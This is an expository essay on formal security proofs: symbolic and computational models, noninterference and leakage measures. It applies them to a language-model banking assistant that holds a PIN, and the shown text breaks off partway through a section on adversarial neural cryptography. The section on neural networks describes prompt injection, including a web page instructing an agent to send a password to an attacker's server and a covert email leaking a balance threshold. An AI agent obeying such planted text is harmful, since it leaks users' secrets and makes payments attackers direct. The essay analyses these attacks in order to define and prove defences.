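# Proving secrecy and other security properties of systems that contain neural networks

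## What a symbolic security proof assumes

A formal security proof is a mathematical argument that a system keeps a stated property, such as the secrecy of a password, against every attacker of a stated kind. Since the early 1980s, researchers have developed such proofs for security protocols, which are exchanges of messages that use cryptography to achieve some goal over an untrusted network. Web browsers run one when they connect to a bank, and electronic passports run others.

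Neural networks are now part of systems with similar goals. An assistant program that reads a person's mail and holds their passwords should keep those passwords secret, and its buyers or regulators may reasonably ask for a proof that it does. The methods that work for protocols can't be applied unchanged, because they depend on assumptions about messages and attackers that a neural network does not meet.

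### Messages as terms

In 1981 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed an attacker who controls the whole network and has unlimited computing power, but who can handle messages only by fixed rules. Proofs against this Dolev–Yao attacker use a symbolic model, where a message is a term, an expression built from names and function symbols, rather than a string of bits. Names stand for keys, identities and nonces (new random numbers that a participant generates for each run). Function symbols stand for operations, so that $\mathrm{senc}(m,k)$ is the message $m$ encrypted under the shared key $k$, and $\langle m,n\rangle$ is $m$ joined to $n$.

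The attacker's abilities are a short list of deduction rules, which Cortier and Kremer (2017), in *Formal Models and Techniques for Analyzing Security Protocols*, set out in full. For shared-key encryption they are:

- from $x$ and $y$, derive $\langle x,y\rangle$;
- from $\langle x,y\rangle$, derive $x$, and likewise $y$;
- from $x$ and $y$, derive $\mathrm{senc}(x,y)$;
- from $\mathrm{senc}(x,y)$ and $y$, derive $x$.

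A secret $s$ stays secret if, in every run of the protocol, the attacker cannot derive it by applying the rules to the messages they can collect.

In a minimal example, Alice and Bob share a key $k$, and Alice sends Bob $\mathrm{senc}(s,k)$. The attacker records this message and also knows the names $a$ and $b$ and a key $c$ of its own. Decrypting the message would yield $s$ but requires $k$, which occurs only as the key of a ciphertext, and no rule extracts a key from that position. Wrapping the ciphertext in further layers and unwrapping it again does not help, because Cortier and Kremer prove that, under these rules, every derivable term has a derivation that uses only subterms of the target and of what the attacker already has. This makes the check finite. It starts with the attacker's knowledge, adds every such subterm that a single rule yields, and repeats until nothing new appears.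 Here the first round adds nothing and $s$ is not in the set, which completes the proof that the attacker cannot derive $s$.

The argument does not depend on the length of $k$ or the choice of cipher. The attacker cannot guess a key because the model has no rule for doing so.

Real attackers also send messages, and this is how they tend to break protocols. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol of 1978, Alice sends Bob her identity and a nonce $N_a$ under Bob's public key. Bob returns $N_a$ with his own nonce $N_b$ under Alice's public key, and Alice sends $N_b$ back under Bob's. Gavin Lowe found a flaw 17 years later. Suppose Alice opens a session with a dishonest party, Charlie. Charlie re-encrypts her first message under Bob's key and sends it to Bob. He cannot read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice, who decrypts it and returns $N_b$ under Charlie's key. Charlie sends $N_b$ to Bob, who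 now believes that he shares it with Alice alone. Charlie never has to break the encryption, because Alice decrypts Bob's reply for him. Lowe fixed this by adding Bob's identity to the second message, so that Alice can see that it did not come from Charlie.

A symbolic proof covers only the situations that the modeller wrote down. Cortier and Kremer note that a model in which Alice talks only to Bob misses Lowe's attack. They also note that Needham and Schroeder explicitly assumed participants who choose to communicate securely, so one can argue about whether Lowe found a flaw in the protocol or in the assumption.

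### Secrecy as two runs that look alike

Underivability is the wrong test for some secrets. In an election where people vote 0 or 1, the attacker can derive both public values from the start, but must not learn which one Alice chose. *Automated verification of selected equivalences for security protocols* (2017) gives the usual formulation, in which a protocol $P(x)$ keeps a true-or-false parameter $x$ secret if no attacker can distinguish $P(\text{true})$ from $P(\text{false})$, written $P(\text{true}) \approx P(\text{false})$.

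A protocol can stop the attacker from deriving a secret and still fail to make two runs equivalent. Suppose Alice encrypts her vote under the election's public key, with no randomness. The attacker can't derive the private key, but it can encrypt 0 itself and compare the result with Alice's ciphertext. A match means she voted 0. If Alice encrypts a fresh random number along with her vote, the attacker's ciphertext won't match whichever way she voted, and the runs in which she votes 0 and 1 become equivalent. A claim of "proved secrecy" can therefore mean either kind, and readers should check which. Equivalence is a two-run property, meaning that it can be checked only by comparing two executions. Noninterference, its counterpart for ordinary programs, is also a two-run property.

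### What ProVerif and Tamarin automate

ProVerif is one of two programs used for much of the practical work. *Modeling and Verifying Security Protocols with the Applied Pi Calculus and ProVerif* (Blanchet) describes how it proves secrecy, authentication and equivalences for any number of sessions and messages of any size. ProVerif translates the protocol into if-then clauses about what the attacker can know. The decryption rule becomes "if the attacker has $\mathrm{senc}(x,y)$ and $y$, it has $x$". Each participant's step becomes a clause of the form "if the attacker can supply the input, it obtains the output". ProVerif then searches for a way to derive the secret from these clauses.

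The clauses give the attacker slightly more power than the original model does. Consider a participant who publishes two encrypted nonces, agrees to decrypt only one ciphertext, and reveals $s$ to anyone who presents both nonces. The protocol keeps $s$ secret because the attacker can learn only one nonce. But a clause can be applied any number of times, so in the translation the attacker decrypts both ciphertexts and obtains $s$. Cortier and Kremer report that such false attacks are rare in practice for underivability. The extra power does not invalidate a proof of secrecy, since a secret that the stronger attacker cannot obtain is also safe from the weaker one in the original model.

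Tamarin describes a protocol as rules that consume some facts about the current state and produce others, and the security property as a logical formula about events and their order. *AutoTam* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2026) lists among its uses TLS (the protocol behind secure web pages), the EMV standard for payment cards, and key agreement in 5G. According to *LeanDY* (Jeanteur, Solitro and colleagues, 2026), existing tools still have difficulty with global state, behaviour that depends on time, and secrets that need to last only until some event.

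Secrecy is undecidable in general, so no tool can halt with the right answer for every protocol. The proof encodes the Post correspondence problem, which is known to be undecidable, as a protocol. The problem is to decide, given a list of word pairs $(u_i,v_i)$, whether some sequence of indices makes the joined $u$'s spell the same string as the joined $v$'s. In the protocol, a participant encrypts each pair under a key that the attacker lacks. Whenever it receives an encrypted pair $(x,y)$, it returns, for each $i$, the encryption of $(xu_i, yv_i)$. It also returns the secret $s$, encrypted with the ciphertext of $(xu_i, xu_i)$ as the key. The attacker can get that key only by building a pair whose halves are equal, which is a solution to the Post problem. A program that decided secrecy for all protocols would therefore also decide the Post problem.

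Secrecy is decidable under some restrictions. Cortier and Kremer give a procedure for deciding it when the number of sessions is bounded. With unbounded sessions, secrecy is decidable if both message size and the number of nonces are bounded, but undecidable if only one of them is. Tools therefore use heuristics, run searches that sometimes never end, or examine only a bounded number of sessions.

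### Bits, probabilities and advantage

In the computational model, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any probabilistic algorithm that runs in time polynomial in a security parameter $\eta$, which one can think of as the key length. This attacker has less time than the Dolev–Yao attacker but is far less restricted, because it can do anything with the bits, including guess.

Since guesses sometimes succeed, security becomes a matter of degree. Hand the attacker $\mathcal A$ a sample from one of two message distributions, $D_0$ or $D_1$, and let it output a bit. Its advantage is

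$$\mathrm{Adv}(\mathcal A)=\bigl|\Pr[\mathcal A(D_1)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal A(D_0)=1]\bigr|.$$

An attacker with no information outputs 1 equally often in both cases, so its advantage is 0. If a fair coin picks the distribution, an attacker with an advantage of 0.02 can name the right one 51% of the time. Under the definition used in *Deciding Indistinguishability* (Koutsos, 2018), the two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient attacker's advantage is negligible, meaning that for every constant $c$, the advantage is smaller than $1/\eta^c$ once $\eta$ is large enough.

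*On Separation Logic, Computational Independence, and Pseudorandomness* (Dal Lago, Davoli and Kapron, 2024) illustrates where such a bound comes from by contrasting two ciphers that differ by one step. The one-time pad combines a message, bit by bit, with a random key of the same length. The ciphertext is statistically independent of the message, so every attacker, however powerful, has advantage exactly 0. The second cipher uses a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short random seed into a long key. It has fewer keys than messages, so some ciphertexts rule out some messages, and an attacker with unlimited time could exploit that. An efficient attacker can't, provided that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the generator's output from random bits.

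That proviso is a hardness assumption, and most of modern cryptography depends on one. The proof is a reduction. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026) explains that it turns any attacker on the scheme into a solver for a problem that people believe is hard, and that the solver should ideally succeed almost as often as the attacker in almost the same time.

### The Abadi–Rogaway theorem

Machines can find proofs in the symbolic model, but the computational model is more realistic, and proofs in it are laborious. Under the conditions of a computational soundness theorem, a symbolic proof implies security in the computational model. *Reconciling Two Views of Cryptography* (Abadi and Rogaway, 2000) contains the theorem that started this line of work.

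Abadi and Rogaway's expressions contain only bits, keys, pairs and encryptions $\{M\}_K$. An attacker's view of an expression is its pattern, in which a blank box, $\square$, replaces every ciphertext whose key the attacker cannot derive. The expression $(\{\{K_1\}_{K_2}\}_{K_3},K_3)$ becomes $(\{\square\}_{K_3},K_3)$, because the attacker has $K_3$ and can open only the outer layer. Two expressions are equivalent if they have the same pattern, up to a renaming of keys. Each expression also yields a distribution over real bit strings when its keys and ciphertexts are produced by an actual key generator and encryption algorithm. The theorem is that if $M$ and $N$ are equivalent, neither contains a key cycle, and the encryption scheme hides repetition, key identity and message length, then their distributions are computationally indistinguishable.

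All three hiding conditions arise because the box carries no label. The pairs $(\{0\}_K,\{0\}_K)$ and $(\{0\}_K,\{1\}_K)$ both become $(\square,\square)$, so real ciphertexts must not reveal that a plaintext has occurred twice. A stateless deterministic cipher reveals this, so encryption needs fresh randomness. The pair $(\{0\}_K,\{1\}_{K'})$ also becomes $(\square,\square)$, so ciphertexts must not reveal whether the same key produced both. An encrypted bundle of eight bits and an encrypted single bit both become $\square$, so ciphertexts must hide plaintext length.

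The standard definition of secure encryption guarantees only that ciphertexts hide whether a message has been repeated. Abadi and Rogaway argue that two common ways of using a block cipher, the CBC and CTR modes, also hide which key was used. Hiding a message's length takes the extra step of padding every message to a fixed maximum length, which is wasteful and assumes that a maximum exists.

A key cycle occurs when a key encrypts itself, either directly, as in $\{K\}_K$, or through other keys, as in $(\{K\}_{K'},\{K'\}_K)$. Symbolic tools typically allow key cycles without a warning. They are dangerous in the computational model because one can modify any secure scheme so that it still meets the definition of security but fails as soon as the attacker sees a single encryption of the key under itself. The modified scheme meets the definition because the definition only covers plaintexts that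 the attacker can choose, which exclude the key when the attacker doesn't know it.

Abadi and Rogaway had no such example for longer cycles, but their proof technique fails on them. It replaces real ciphertexts with encryptions of 0, one hidden key at a time, starting with a key that no other hidden key encrypts. The definition of secure encryption covers this key because it is used only to encrypt and never appears inside a hidden message. In a cycle, every key is encrypted under another, so the proof has nowhere to start. Without cycles, if $M$ and $N$ have $m$ and $n$ hidden keys, the replacements form a chain of $m+n$ steps from one expression to the other. An attacker who distinguishes $M$ from $N$ with advantage $\varepsilon$ must have advantage at least $\varepsilon/(m+n)$ at some step, which gives an attack on the encryption scheme.

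Later work loosened some of these conditions. The dissertation *Formal Methods for the Analysis of Security Protocols* allows key cycles by strengthening the computational model, and handles ciphertexts that reveal length by using a more general class of logics. The definition of a key cycle is also disputed. *Deciding security properties for cryptographic protocols. Application to key cycles* (2007) describes Abadi and Rogaway's definition as generally considered too strict, because it forbids a key encrypted under itself even inside a ciphertext that the attacker can't open.

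The larger gap is that the theorem covers an eavesdropper looking at data, but not whole protocols in which the attacker can interfere. Theorems that cover such protocols require stronger assumptions. *Verifying Cryptographic Security Implementations in C Using Automated Model Extraction* (2020) summarises a 2009 result by Backes and colleagues, which requires encryption to stay secure even against an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. The participants must also use fresh randomness every time, use only honestly generated decryption keys, and never send such a key to anyone.

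*CryptoVerif* (Blanchet, 2023) documents a tool that works directly on bit strings instead of symbols. It computes a numerical bound on the attacker's chance of success from the number of sessions and the chance of breaking each cryptographic component. The bound still depends on the assumptions about those components being correct. Koutsos points out that when tools of this kind fail to find a proof, the failure doesn't show whether the protocol is secure.

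### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, where $\theta$ stands for its weights. Large networks have billions of weights. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, applies a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0,x)$ to each entry, and passes the result to the next layer. A training algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error of the output, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The error score is usually the only specification of the right output.

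A language model is a neural network that works on text. A program splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network returns a probability for each possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The model's context is the text it receives when it runs, which commonly mixes the developer's instructions, the user's request, private data and retrieved documents. An agent is a language model run in a loop that lets it act. When the model's output contains a request to call a tool, such as one that sends an e-mail or opens a web page, the program carries out the call and adds the result to the context.

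This arrangement makes prompt injection possible, in which an attacker steers the model's output by planting text for it to read. Suppose an agent's context holds a password $s$, and the user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to open an address on the attacker's server with the password added at the end. If the model outputs that tool call, the program executes it and sends $s$ to the attacker, even if TLS protects the connection. Like Alice in Lowe's attack, the agent is an honest party that decrypts messages for the attacker.

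Lowe could fix the protocol by adding a name to a message because Alice follows a program that checks the name. Developers also mark the source of each part of a network's context, but the network receives these marks as more tokens, and the definition of $f_\theta$ does not guarantee that its output will depend on them as the developers intended.

### Where the network falls outside the model

Symbolic proofs need a grammar of messages. In Abadi and Rogaway's expressions, a pair is never equal to a ciphertext, and when they convert expressions into bits, they tag each string with its type to preserve the distinction. So it is always clear whether and where a secret occurs in a message. One could write a model's output as a term, a long nested pair of tokens, but the secret $s$ would not be a subterm of it in any useful sense. If $s$ is a password, a model can leak it without including $s$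 in the output, by spelling it backwards, translating it, or mentioning that it is the name of the user's first dog.

The proofs also need rules or equations that cover everything an attacker can compute from a message. Suppose a modeller adds a symbol $\mathrm{nn}(x)$ for the network's output on context $x$. With no equations attached, $\mathrm{nn}$ behaves like a perfect hash function. The attacker can never recover $x$, so the proof succeeds because the modeller has assumed its conclusion. If the modeller instead adds a rule that derives $x$ from $\mathrm{nn}(x)$, the attacker learns everything the network ever reads. This is safe to assume, but it leaves no secret in the context to protect. For a given set of weights, what an attacker can learn from the output is somewhere between these two extremes, varies with the input, and has no known short list of equations to describe it.

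Encryption avoids this difficulty because its security rests on a hardness assumption. The box $\square$ is justified because anyone who could learn what it hides could also break a block cipher, which many capable people have tried and failed to do. Ordinary training provides no comparable justification. It lowers the average error on examples, which doesn't bound the advantage of an attacker who chooses the input. If a model prints the password because someone asked for it, the attacker hasn't solved any hard problem, so the attack doesn't contradict any hardness assumption.

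## Stating secrecy without symbolic terms

One can define secrecy by whether an observer would have seen anything different had the secret been different. This definition doesn't require specifying where in a message the secret sits. Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard University, calls such definitions extensional because they refer only to a system's observable behaviour, not to how it works inside. They apply as readily to a neural network as to a protocol, since stating them doesn't require understanding the network's weights.

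### A bank assistant with three secrets

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on a language model. The bank takes a general-purpose model and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on old messages from customers. When someone opens a conversation, the bank's software puts the account holder's details into the context, including a four-digit PIN so that the assistant can check the one the person types. The assistant can also call tools that look up balances and make payments. The tools identify themselves to the bank's servers with an API key, a long random password for programs.

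The bank wants to protect the API key, the PIN and the old messages, which differ in how they can affect the network's replies. The network never needs to receive the key, because the program that carries out tool calls can add it after the network has generated the call. The PIN is in the context, so every token of a reply may depend on it. The old messages are no longer present as text, but they changed the weights, so every reply to every customer may depend on them slightly.

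### Noninterference

Earlier security models mostly listed rules about who may read or write what. Purdue University's lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* point out that the best-known of these, the Bell–LaPadula model, describes mechanisms that block illegal flows of information but does not define the absence of such flows. Goguen and Meseguer's *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) supplied a definition, called noninterference.

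They model a system as a machine with several users. Each command changes the machine's state, and what a user sees depends on the current state. Let $w$ be a sequence of commands, each marked with the user who issued it, and let $[\![w]\!]_u$ be what user $u$ sees at the end. Let $p_G(w)$ be the same sequence after deleting every command from a group of users $G$. Then $G$ does not interfere with a second group $G'$ if

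$$[\![w]\!]_u=[\![p_G(w)]\!]_u$$

for every sequence $w$ and every user $u$ in $G'$. The members of $G$ might as well have done nothing. Goguen and Meseguer apply the same idea to sets of commands. If the commands that create, change and delete a certain file do not interfere with $u$, and the file did not exist at the start, then the system will always tell $u$ that it doesn't exist, whatever anyone else has done to it.

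In the bank's case the secret is a stored value, the PIN $s$. Let $A(x,s)$ be the assistant's reply when the observer types $x$. If the software always picks the most probable next token, the reply is a fixed function of $x$ and $s$, and noninterference means that $A(x,s)=A(x,s')$ for every message $x$ and every two PINs $s$ and $s'$. An assistant that leaks information about the PIN on only one strange message still fails this condition.

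Most deployed models pick tokens at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same message and PIN can produce different replies. Gray (1992) extended noninterference to probabilistic systems. For the assistant, the condition becomes

$$\Pr[A(x,s)=y]=\Pr[A(x,s')=y]$$

for every message $x$, every possible reply $y$ and every two PINs. If the observer can send several messages, choosing each one after reading the last reply, then $x$ stands for the whole strategy and $y$ for the whole conversation. Perfect secrecy for encryption has the same form, as Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, show: each ciphertext must be equally probable whichever message the sender encrypted. The one-time pad meets this condition.

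### Why one transcript is never enough

A transcript in which the assistant prints a customer's PIN, 4821, does not by itself refute noninterference. An assistant that prints 4821 to everybody would satisfy the definition, and so would one that prints four random digits and happens to match the PIN. Such a coincidence is rare, so a tester would be right to suspect a leak. But that suspicion depends on a belief about what the assistant would have printed if the PIN had been different, which the transcript doesn't show.

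A transcript that doesn't contain the secret does not confirm secrecy either. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe a planted instruction to send an e-mail reading "rich!" if the account balance is above some threshold. The e-mail doesn't state the balance, and even if it never arrives, the attacker learns that the balance is below the threshold.

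Clarkson and Schneider formally distinguish properties of single runs from properties of whole sets of runs, which they call hyperproperties. A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file" is a property of single runs, because one can check each run by itself and a single bad run refutes it. Noninterference is a hyperproperty, because whether a run is acceptable depends on which other runs the system has. For deterministic systems, two runs refute noninterference if they have the same public input, different secrets and different visible outputs.

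This leads to a standard proof technique, which is to make a second copy of the program with its own variables, give both copies the same public input and different secrets, and prove that their visible outputs always match. That match is an ordinary property of the combined program, so ordinary verification tools can try to prove it. A randomised assistant may produce different outputs on two runs with the same PIN, so one has to compare the probability distributions of its outputs under the two secrets instead. A tester who only collects transcripts can estimate these distributions but cannot know them exactly.

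Testing can't confirm the property either, because there are too many messages to try. For a given message, one could compare PIN 0000 with each of the other 9,999 PINs, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ messages of 20 tokens.

A weaker condition requires only that the secret not change which outputs are possible, but proving this about a design doesn't guarantee it for the finished program. Clarkson and Schneider consider a system whose specification lets it output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The specification meets the condition because the set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. A program that always outputs the secret bit also conforms to the specification, yet it reveals the secret. Similarly, a design document that permits both formal and informal greetings meets the condition, but a developer's program could follow the document and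 still leak information by choosing the greeting based on the PIN. Properties that a single run or a pair of runs can refute don't have this problem, because a conforming program has only runs that its specification allows, and so adds no new bad runs or pairs.

### Measuring a partial leak

Exact equality of probabilities is a strict condition, and there is no obvious reason to expect a network that computes its reply from the whole context to meet it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) recovered four-digit secrets from models' replies to harmless requests. We therefore need to quantify how large a leak is.

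Fairoze and colleagues define leakage through a guessing game. A challenger draws a context at random, and the attacker sends a fixed number of prompts, reads the replies, and guesses whether some statement about the context is true. For example, suppose an assistant greets the customer formally with probability 0.6 when the PIN is even and 0.4 when it is odd, and its behaviour doesn't otherwise depend on the PIN. If the attacker sees one greeting and the statement is "the PIN is even", the best strategy is to guess even after a formal greeting and odd after an informal one. This is right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a blind guess.

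The attacker's advantage is $|0.6-0.4|=0.2$ under the formula cryptographers use for two distributions. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) instead uses the distance between the success rate and one half, which gives 0.1 for the same leak. Reports of an advantage should therefore state which formula was used.

An attacker's success rate can be misleading without a baseline. *Bayes Security* (Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who wants to know whether a record, such as one of the bank's old messages, was in a model's training data. If only 10% of the candidate records were in it, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without learning anything.

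Statistical distance, also called total variation distance, compares the two distributions without mentioning an attacker. It is half the sum of the differences in probability over all outputs:

$$\tfrac12\bigl(|0.6-0.4|+|0.4-0.6|\bigr)=0.2.$$

Statistical distance equals the advantage of the best attacker with unlimited computing power, so an upper bound on it covers every attacker who sees the same outputs. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues use it because the bank doesn't know what the attacker believes beforehand. The attacker may know, for example, that many people choose a birth year. They divide the best attacker's error rate after seeing the output by the error rate before. They prove that this ratio is smallest, which is the worst case, when the attacker has narrowed the secret to the two values that are easiest to tell apart and thinks them equally likely. The ratio is then 1 minus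 the statistical distance between the output distributions for those two values. For the greeting, the error rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so the ratio is 0.8.

*Quantitative Information Flow for Scheduler-Dependent Systems* (2015) gives two definitions of leakage in bits. One is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty. If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, formal and informal greetings are equally common overall, so the uncertainty about the greeting is 1 bit. For someone who already knows the PIN, it is 0.971 bits. The difference, about 0.029 bits, is how much the greeting reveals about the PIN.

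Min-entropy leakage is about guessing the whole secret in one try. Before the greeting, the attacker's chance is 1 in 10,000. Afterwards the attacker names any even PIN or any odd one, according to the greeting, and the chance is

$$\frac{0.6}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.6}{10{,}000}=\frac{1.2}{10{,}000}.$$

The chance has grown by a factor of 1.2, so the leakage is $\log_2 1.2\approx 0.263$ bits. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) calls that factor multiplicative leakage and defines an additive version, the difference between the two chances. The additive leakage is 0.00002 if the secret is the PIN, but 0.1 if it is whether the PIN is even.

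These measures can disagree about which of two systems is safer. Compare the greeting with an assistant that prints the full PIN in one reply out of 1,000, at random, and otherwise reveals nothing:

| Measure, for one reply | Greeting depends on PIN | PIN printed once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical distance, worst pair of PINs | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Mutual information | 0.029 bits | 0.013 bits |
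| Min-entropy leakage | 0.263 bits | 3.46 bits |
| Chance of guessing the PIN | 0.012% | 0.11% |

The second assistant scores better on statistical distance and mutual information, yet with a million customers it would reveal about a thousand PINs in a single round of replies. Both measures average over replies, so a rare but serious leak has little effect on them. Differential privacy would expose the leak because it bounds the ratio between the probabilities of each output under different PINs, and printing 4821 has probability 0.001 under one PIN and 0 under all the others.

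The number of replies matters as much as the measure. An attacker who collects 101 independent greetings and guesses the parity by majority is right about 98% of the time. But the greeting depends only on parity, so even a million greetings would leave 5,000 possible PINs. After 1,000 replies from the other assistant, the attacker has a 63% chance of having the exact PIN. A bound for one reply is therefore incomplete without a limit on how many replies the attacker can see, or a calculation of how the leak accumulates.

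### Permitted release

The bank's assistant cannot satisfy noninterference because it has to tell the customer whether the PIN they typed was correct, and that answer depends on the secret PIN. *Belief in Information Flow* explains that noninterference is too restrictive for programs that must release some information, but that a policy allowing any flow through an approved release mechanism does not limit how much they leak.

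A declassification is a deliberate, permitted release of information about a secret. To allow for one in the definition, let $r(x,s)$ be the information that the bank is willing to release when the observer types $x$ and the PIN is $s$. The assistant must then give the same distribution of replies to $x$ for any two PINs $s$ and $s'$ with $r(x,s)=r(x,s')$. For the PIN check, $r$ is "correct" or "incorrect", so the distribution of replies to a wrong guess must be the same whatever the actual PIN is. An assistant that tells people how many of the leading digits they got right violates this condition, and lets an attacker find the PIN in at most 40 tries instead of 10,000.

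The formal policy has to limit the number of PIN checks as well as specify $r$ for a single message. Without a limit, an attacker can try every PIN, and each answer is a permitted release. Banks allow only a few attempts. With three attempts and equally likely PINs, the attacker succeeds with probability 3 in 10,000. Policies of the form "at most $k$ bits leak per execution", which *Belief in Information Flow* gives as an example of a quantitative property, also need a limit on the number of executions. If each conversation can leak one bit, 14 conversations are enough to convey a PIN.

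Some releases look harmless but reveal a secret when someone combines them. Suppose the assistant may tell a shop whether a customer's balance covers a purchase. By choosing the prices well, the shop can find any balance below £1 million to the penny with 27 questions. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly excluded from their approach the problem of what people can infer from information they are authorised to have. A proof that the assistant releases only the permitted answers would be correct here, but the shop could still work out the customer's balance.

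A release policy can also make the theorem empty. If the bank permits the release of "whatever the assistant judges relevant to the request", it permits every leak. A policy that permits "a summary of the account" has the same defect when the network writes the summary, because proving that only the summary gets out doesn't limit what the network puts in it. People have to be able to inspect what the function $r$ means without trusting the network. Garby and colleagues argue for making each exception an explicit instruction in the program, so that a reviewer can find it and decide whether it is acceptable.

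The three secrets need different policies. For the API key, the bank can forbid any release. The old messages are harder to write a policy for, since a fine-tuned model that didn't depend on them would be pointless. A reasonable policy permits a small, stated difference in behaviour between the model and one trained without a particular customer's messages.

### Norms that only a judge can apply

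Much of what people mean by discretion can't be expressed as a function $r$. A bank may discuss a customer's bankruptcy with its debt adviser, but usually shouldn't discuss it with a prospective landlord unless the customer has asked it to. Whether a reply is appropriate depends on who is asking, why, and what the customer would expect.

Researchers test models against such norms with a judge, either a person or another model, who decides whether each reply disclosed something irrelevant to the request. Fairoze and colleagues object that these judges inspect only the meaning of the text, while secrets can also affect its length, formatting and style. Any judge would approve both of the assistant's greetings, although together they violate noninterference. Conversely, the assistant can comply with the bank's formal policy and still betray the customer, for example by telling the balance to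 a caller who knows the PIN because they used to live with the customer.

One could try to formalize the norm as a rule that the assistant may send only replies that a certain judge model approves. A short program can enforce this rule, and one can prove that it does. But the theorem would show only that the judge approved every reply sent, and the judge is another neural network about which nobody has proved anything.

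Goguen and Meseguer divided the work of security into four stages: finding out what a community needs, expressing it as a formal requirement, modeling the system, and verifying that the model meets the requirement. They wrote that only verification is purely mathematical. For an assistant, the first two stages often mean replacing a subtle norm with a blunt rule, such as never sending bankruptcy records to anyone but the customer and named staff. The rule blocks some replies that everyone would have welcomed, but one can prove something about it.

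### Integrity as the mirror image

Secrecy restricts what secret inputs may affect, while integrity requires that changing an untrusted input not change any trusted action. Goguen and Meseguer's definition also covers integrity without alteration. Let $G$ be the people who write the web pages and invoices that the assistant reads, and let $G'$ be the bank's payment system. If $G$ doesn't interfere with $G'$, no text on an invoice can cause or redirect a payment. Prompt injection is a failure of integrity, even when the attacker is trying to steal a secret.

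Alpay and Alpay give a graded version for agents. It requires that the probability of a forbidden action differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between the case where the attacker writes the untrusted text and the case where the text is harmless. Whatever the policy allows the agent to take from the text is the same in both cases.

That allowance corresponds to declassification. A customer who says "pay this invoice" wants the amount to come from the invoice, so the bank has to let the invoice influence the payment and specify how, for instance by accepting only amounts below £500 and payees the customer has already saved. Secrecy and integrity also have to be tracked separately. Garby and colleagues label data as secret, untrusted, both or neither, and the bank has data of all four kinds. The PIN is secret and trusted, a web page is public and untrusted, a confidential letter from a stranger is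 secret and untrusted, and the bank's published opening hours are public and trusted.

Integrity in this sense is weaker than correctness. An assistant that mistakenly pays every bill twice still satisfies integrity if it would do so regardless of what the invoices contain.

### Four choices behind every claim

The claim "the assistant keeps its customers' secrets" is too vague to prove or refute. A usable claim specifies what is secret, who the observer is, what the attacker can do, and what information may be released.

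The observer is the easiest part of a secrecy statement to overlook. A theorem about the text of replies doesn't cover how long they took, which tools the assistant called, or whether it replied at all. For example, the noninterference theorem of Garby and colleagues doesn't cover leaks through a program's failure to finish.

The assumed attackers vary just as much. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues assume an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power who cannot influence the secret. The attacker in Alpay and Alpay writes the documents and tool results that the agent reads, but can't edit the developer's instructions. Fairoze and colleagues let the attacker practise on the same model with invented secrets before sending messages to the real assistant. Their attacker sees only the text of the replies, not the network's probabilities, and has to know the secret's length. A guarantee against one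 of these attackers may not hold against the others.

For the bank, the choices might look like this:

| | API key | PIN | Old customer messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The whole key | Any fact about the PIN | Whether one customer's messages were in the training data, and their content |
| Observer | Anyone who sees replies or the model's tool requests | The person in the conversation, who sees replies and their timing | All users together, for as long as the model is in service |
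| Attacker's powers | Writes web pages and documents that the assistant reads | Sends any messages, with three attempts at the PIN | Sends any number of messages and may obtain the weights |
| Permitted release | None | Whether each attempt was correct | A small, stated difference from a model trained without that customer |

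## What attack tests can and cannot show

The bank can check such a claim most directly by attacking its own assistant. It can hire people to try to extract the PIN, or train a second neural network to do it, and count the successes. A successful attack refutes the claim, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the claim covers every attacker with the stated powers and the test involved only one.

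### A cipher trained against an eavesdropper

Martín Abadi, who helped prove the first computational soundness theorem, later tried to make secrecy a training objective. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) trained three networks, named Alice, Bob and Eve, without prescribing a cipher. Alice receives a random 16-bit message $P$ and a random 16-bit key $K$, and outputs a ciphertext of 16 numbers. Bob receives the ciphertext and the key, Eve receives only the ciphertext, and both try to reproduce $P$.

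Let $d(P,P')=\sum_i|P_i-P'_i|$ be the distance between a message and a guess. The average errors of Eve and Bob are

$$L_E=\mathbb E_{P,K}\,d\bigl(P,\mathrm{Eve}(\mathrm{Alice}(P,K))\bigr),\qquad L_B=\mathbb E_{P,K}\,d\bigl(P,\mathrm{Bob}(\mathrm{Alice}(P,K),K)\bigr).$$

Eve's training minimises $L_E$. In the ideal version, Alice and Bob's training minimises

$$L_{AB}=L_B-\min_{\theta_E}L_E,$$

where $\theta_E$ stands for Eve's weights. The minimum means that Alice and Bob have to defeat the best Eve that this kind of network allows.

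Abadi and Andersen only approximated this. They alternated between training Alice and Bob on one batch of examples and training Eve on two, rather than computing the best Eve for each version of Alice. They also changed the target to 8 wrong bits out of 16, the average from guessing, because an Eve that gets all 16 wrong can get them all right by flipping its answers. If Eve gets $e$ bits wrong, the term for Eve in Alice and Bob's loss is $(8-e)^2/8^2$.

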